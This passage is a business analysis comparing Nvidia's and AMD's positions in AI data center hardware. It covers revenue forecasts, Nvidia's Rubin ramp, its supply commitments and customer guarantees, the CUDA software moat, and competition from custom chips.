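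AMD forecasts a far larger market for AI accelerators in 2030, at $1.4 trillion. If AMD won a tenth of that and half of the CPU market, its revenue from the two would be $250 billion a year, about 15 times its data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue is already running at $430 billion a year. At the July launch, Su argued that no one company could serve such a market, which supports the case for a strong second supplier more than for a new leader.

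### Nvidia's head start in racks and parts

#### Rubin's first quarter

Nvidia's Rubin platform generated nearly $20 billion in revenue in its first quarter of production shipments, more than AMD's data center business did in all of 2025. Nvidia calls it the fastest product ramp in its history. The largest cloud companies put the systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

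Blackwood points out that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price. At a plausible but unconfirmed $4 million to $5 million a rack, $20 billion would be 4,000 to 5,000 racks. A similar estimate based on AMD's forecast gives about 700 Helios racks in the fourth quarter. Helios and Vera Rubin may have similar specifications, but Nvidia is making far more racks than AMD.

#### $390 billion of supply commitments

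By the end of October 2026, Nvidia had promised to buy $390 billion of parts and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. It attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Tom's Hardware published the schedule.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Purchases due |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
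| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

The 2028 figure is more than twice AMD's forecast revenue for 2027, and it makes Nvidia's growth forecast easier to believe. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% that year, so the products behind $741 billion of sales would cost it $200 billion to $208 billion to make. The match with $203 billion is rough, because the cost of sales includes other items and some parts bought in one year go into products sold in the next. But it suggests Nvidia has already arranged to buy most of what it needs.

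Nvidia's large supply commitments can hurt AMD by tying up scarce memory and packaging capacity. The two companies compete for the same suppliers, and Kress said Nvidia could pay some of them in advance to help them expand. The commitments are also a risk for Nvidia, because if demand for AI hardware fell, it would still have to take the parts or pay to get out of the contracts. AMD could then fare relatively better because it had committed to less.

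Nvidia also backs its customers' data centers with guarantees on a scale AMD can't match. Its maximum exposure under guarantees reached $118 billion, of which $105 billion is for a data center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. AMD's guarantees came to $4.1 billion at the end of June. OpenAI is one of AMD's two largest customers for Helios, so Nvidia's support for the Ohio campus bears directly on AMD's future orders.

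#### Customers and software

Nvidia's lead in software matters most to customers smaller than OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In a July discussion carried by SiliconANGLE (2026), O'Donnell argued that AI tools for converting CUDA programs were weakening that lead. Another participant, Johal, doubted that this would happen quickly, because Nvidia had built up its developer libraries over many years. SiliconANGLE also reported that Jacob Bourne, an analyst at Emarketer, still called Nvidia's advantage "formidable", though he thought AMD was becoming a competitor in complete AI systems.

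Nvidia is growing fastest among smaller buyers. Its sales to the largest cloud companies rose 71% in a year, to $60.1 billion. Sales to AI cloud providers, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195%, to $47.5 billion, more than five times AMD's entire data center revenue. AMD's announced Helios orders come mostly from a few very large companies, so it has little to sell yet in the part of the market that is adding the most to Nvidia's lead.

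The giants can also design their own AI chips. On the November call, an analyst asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its share against such chips, and Kress did not answer directly. If custom chips take sales from Nvidia, the ratio of its data center revenue to AMD's could fall even if AMD wins none of that business.
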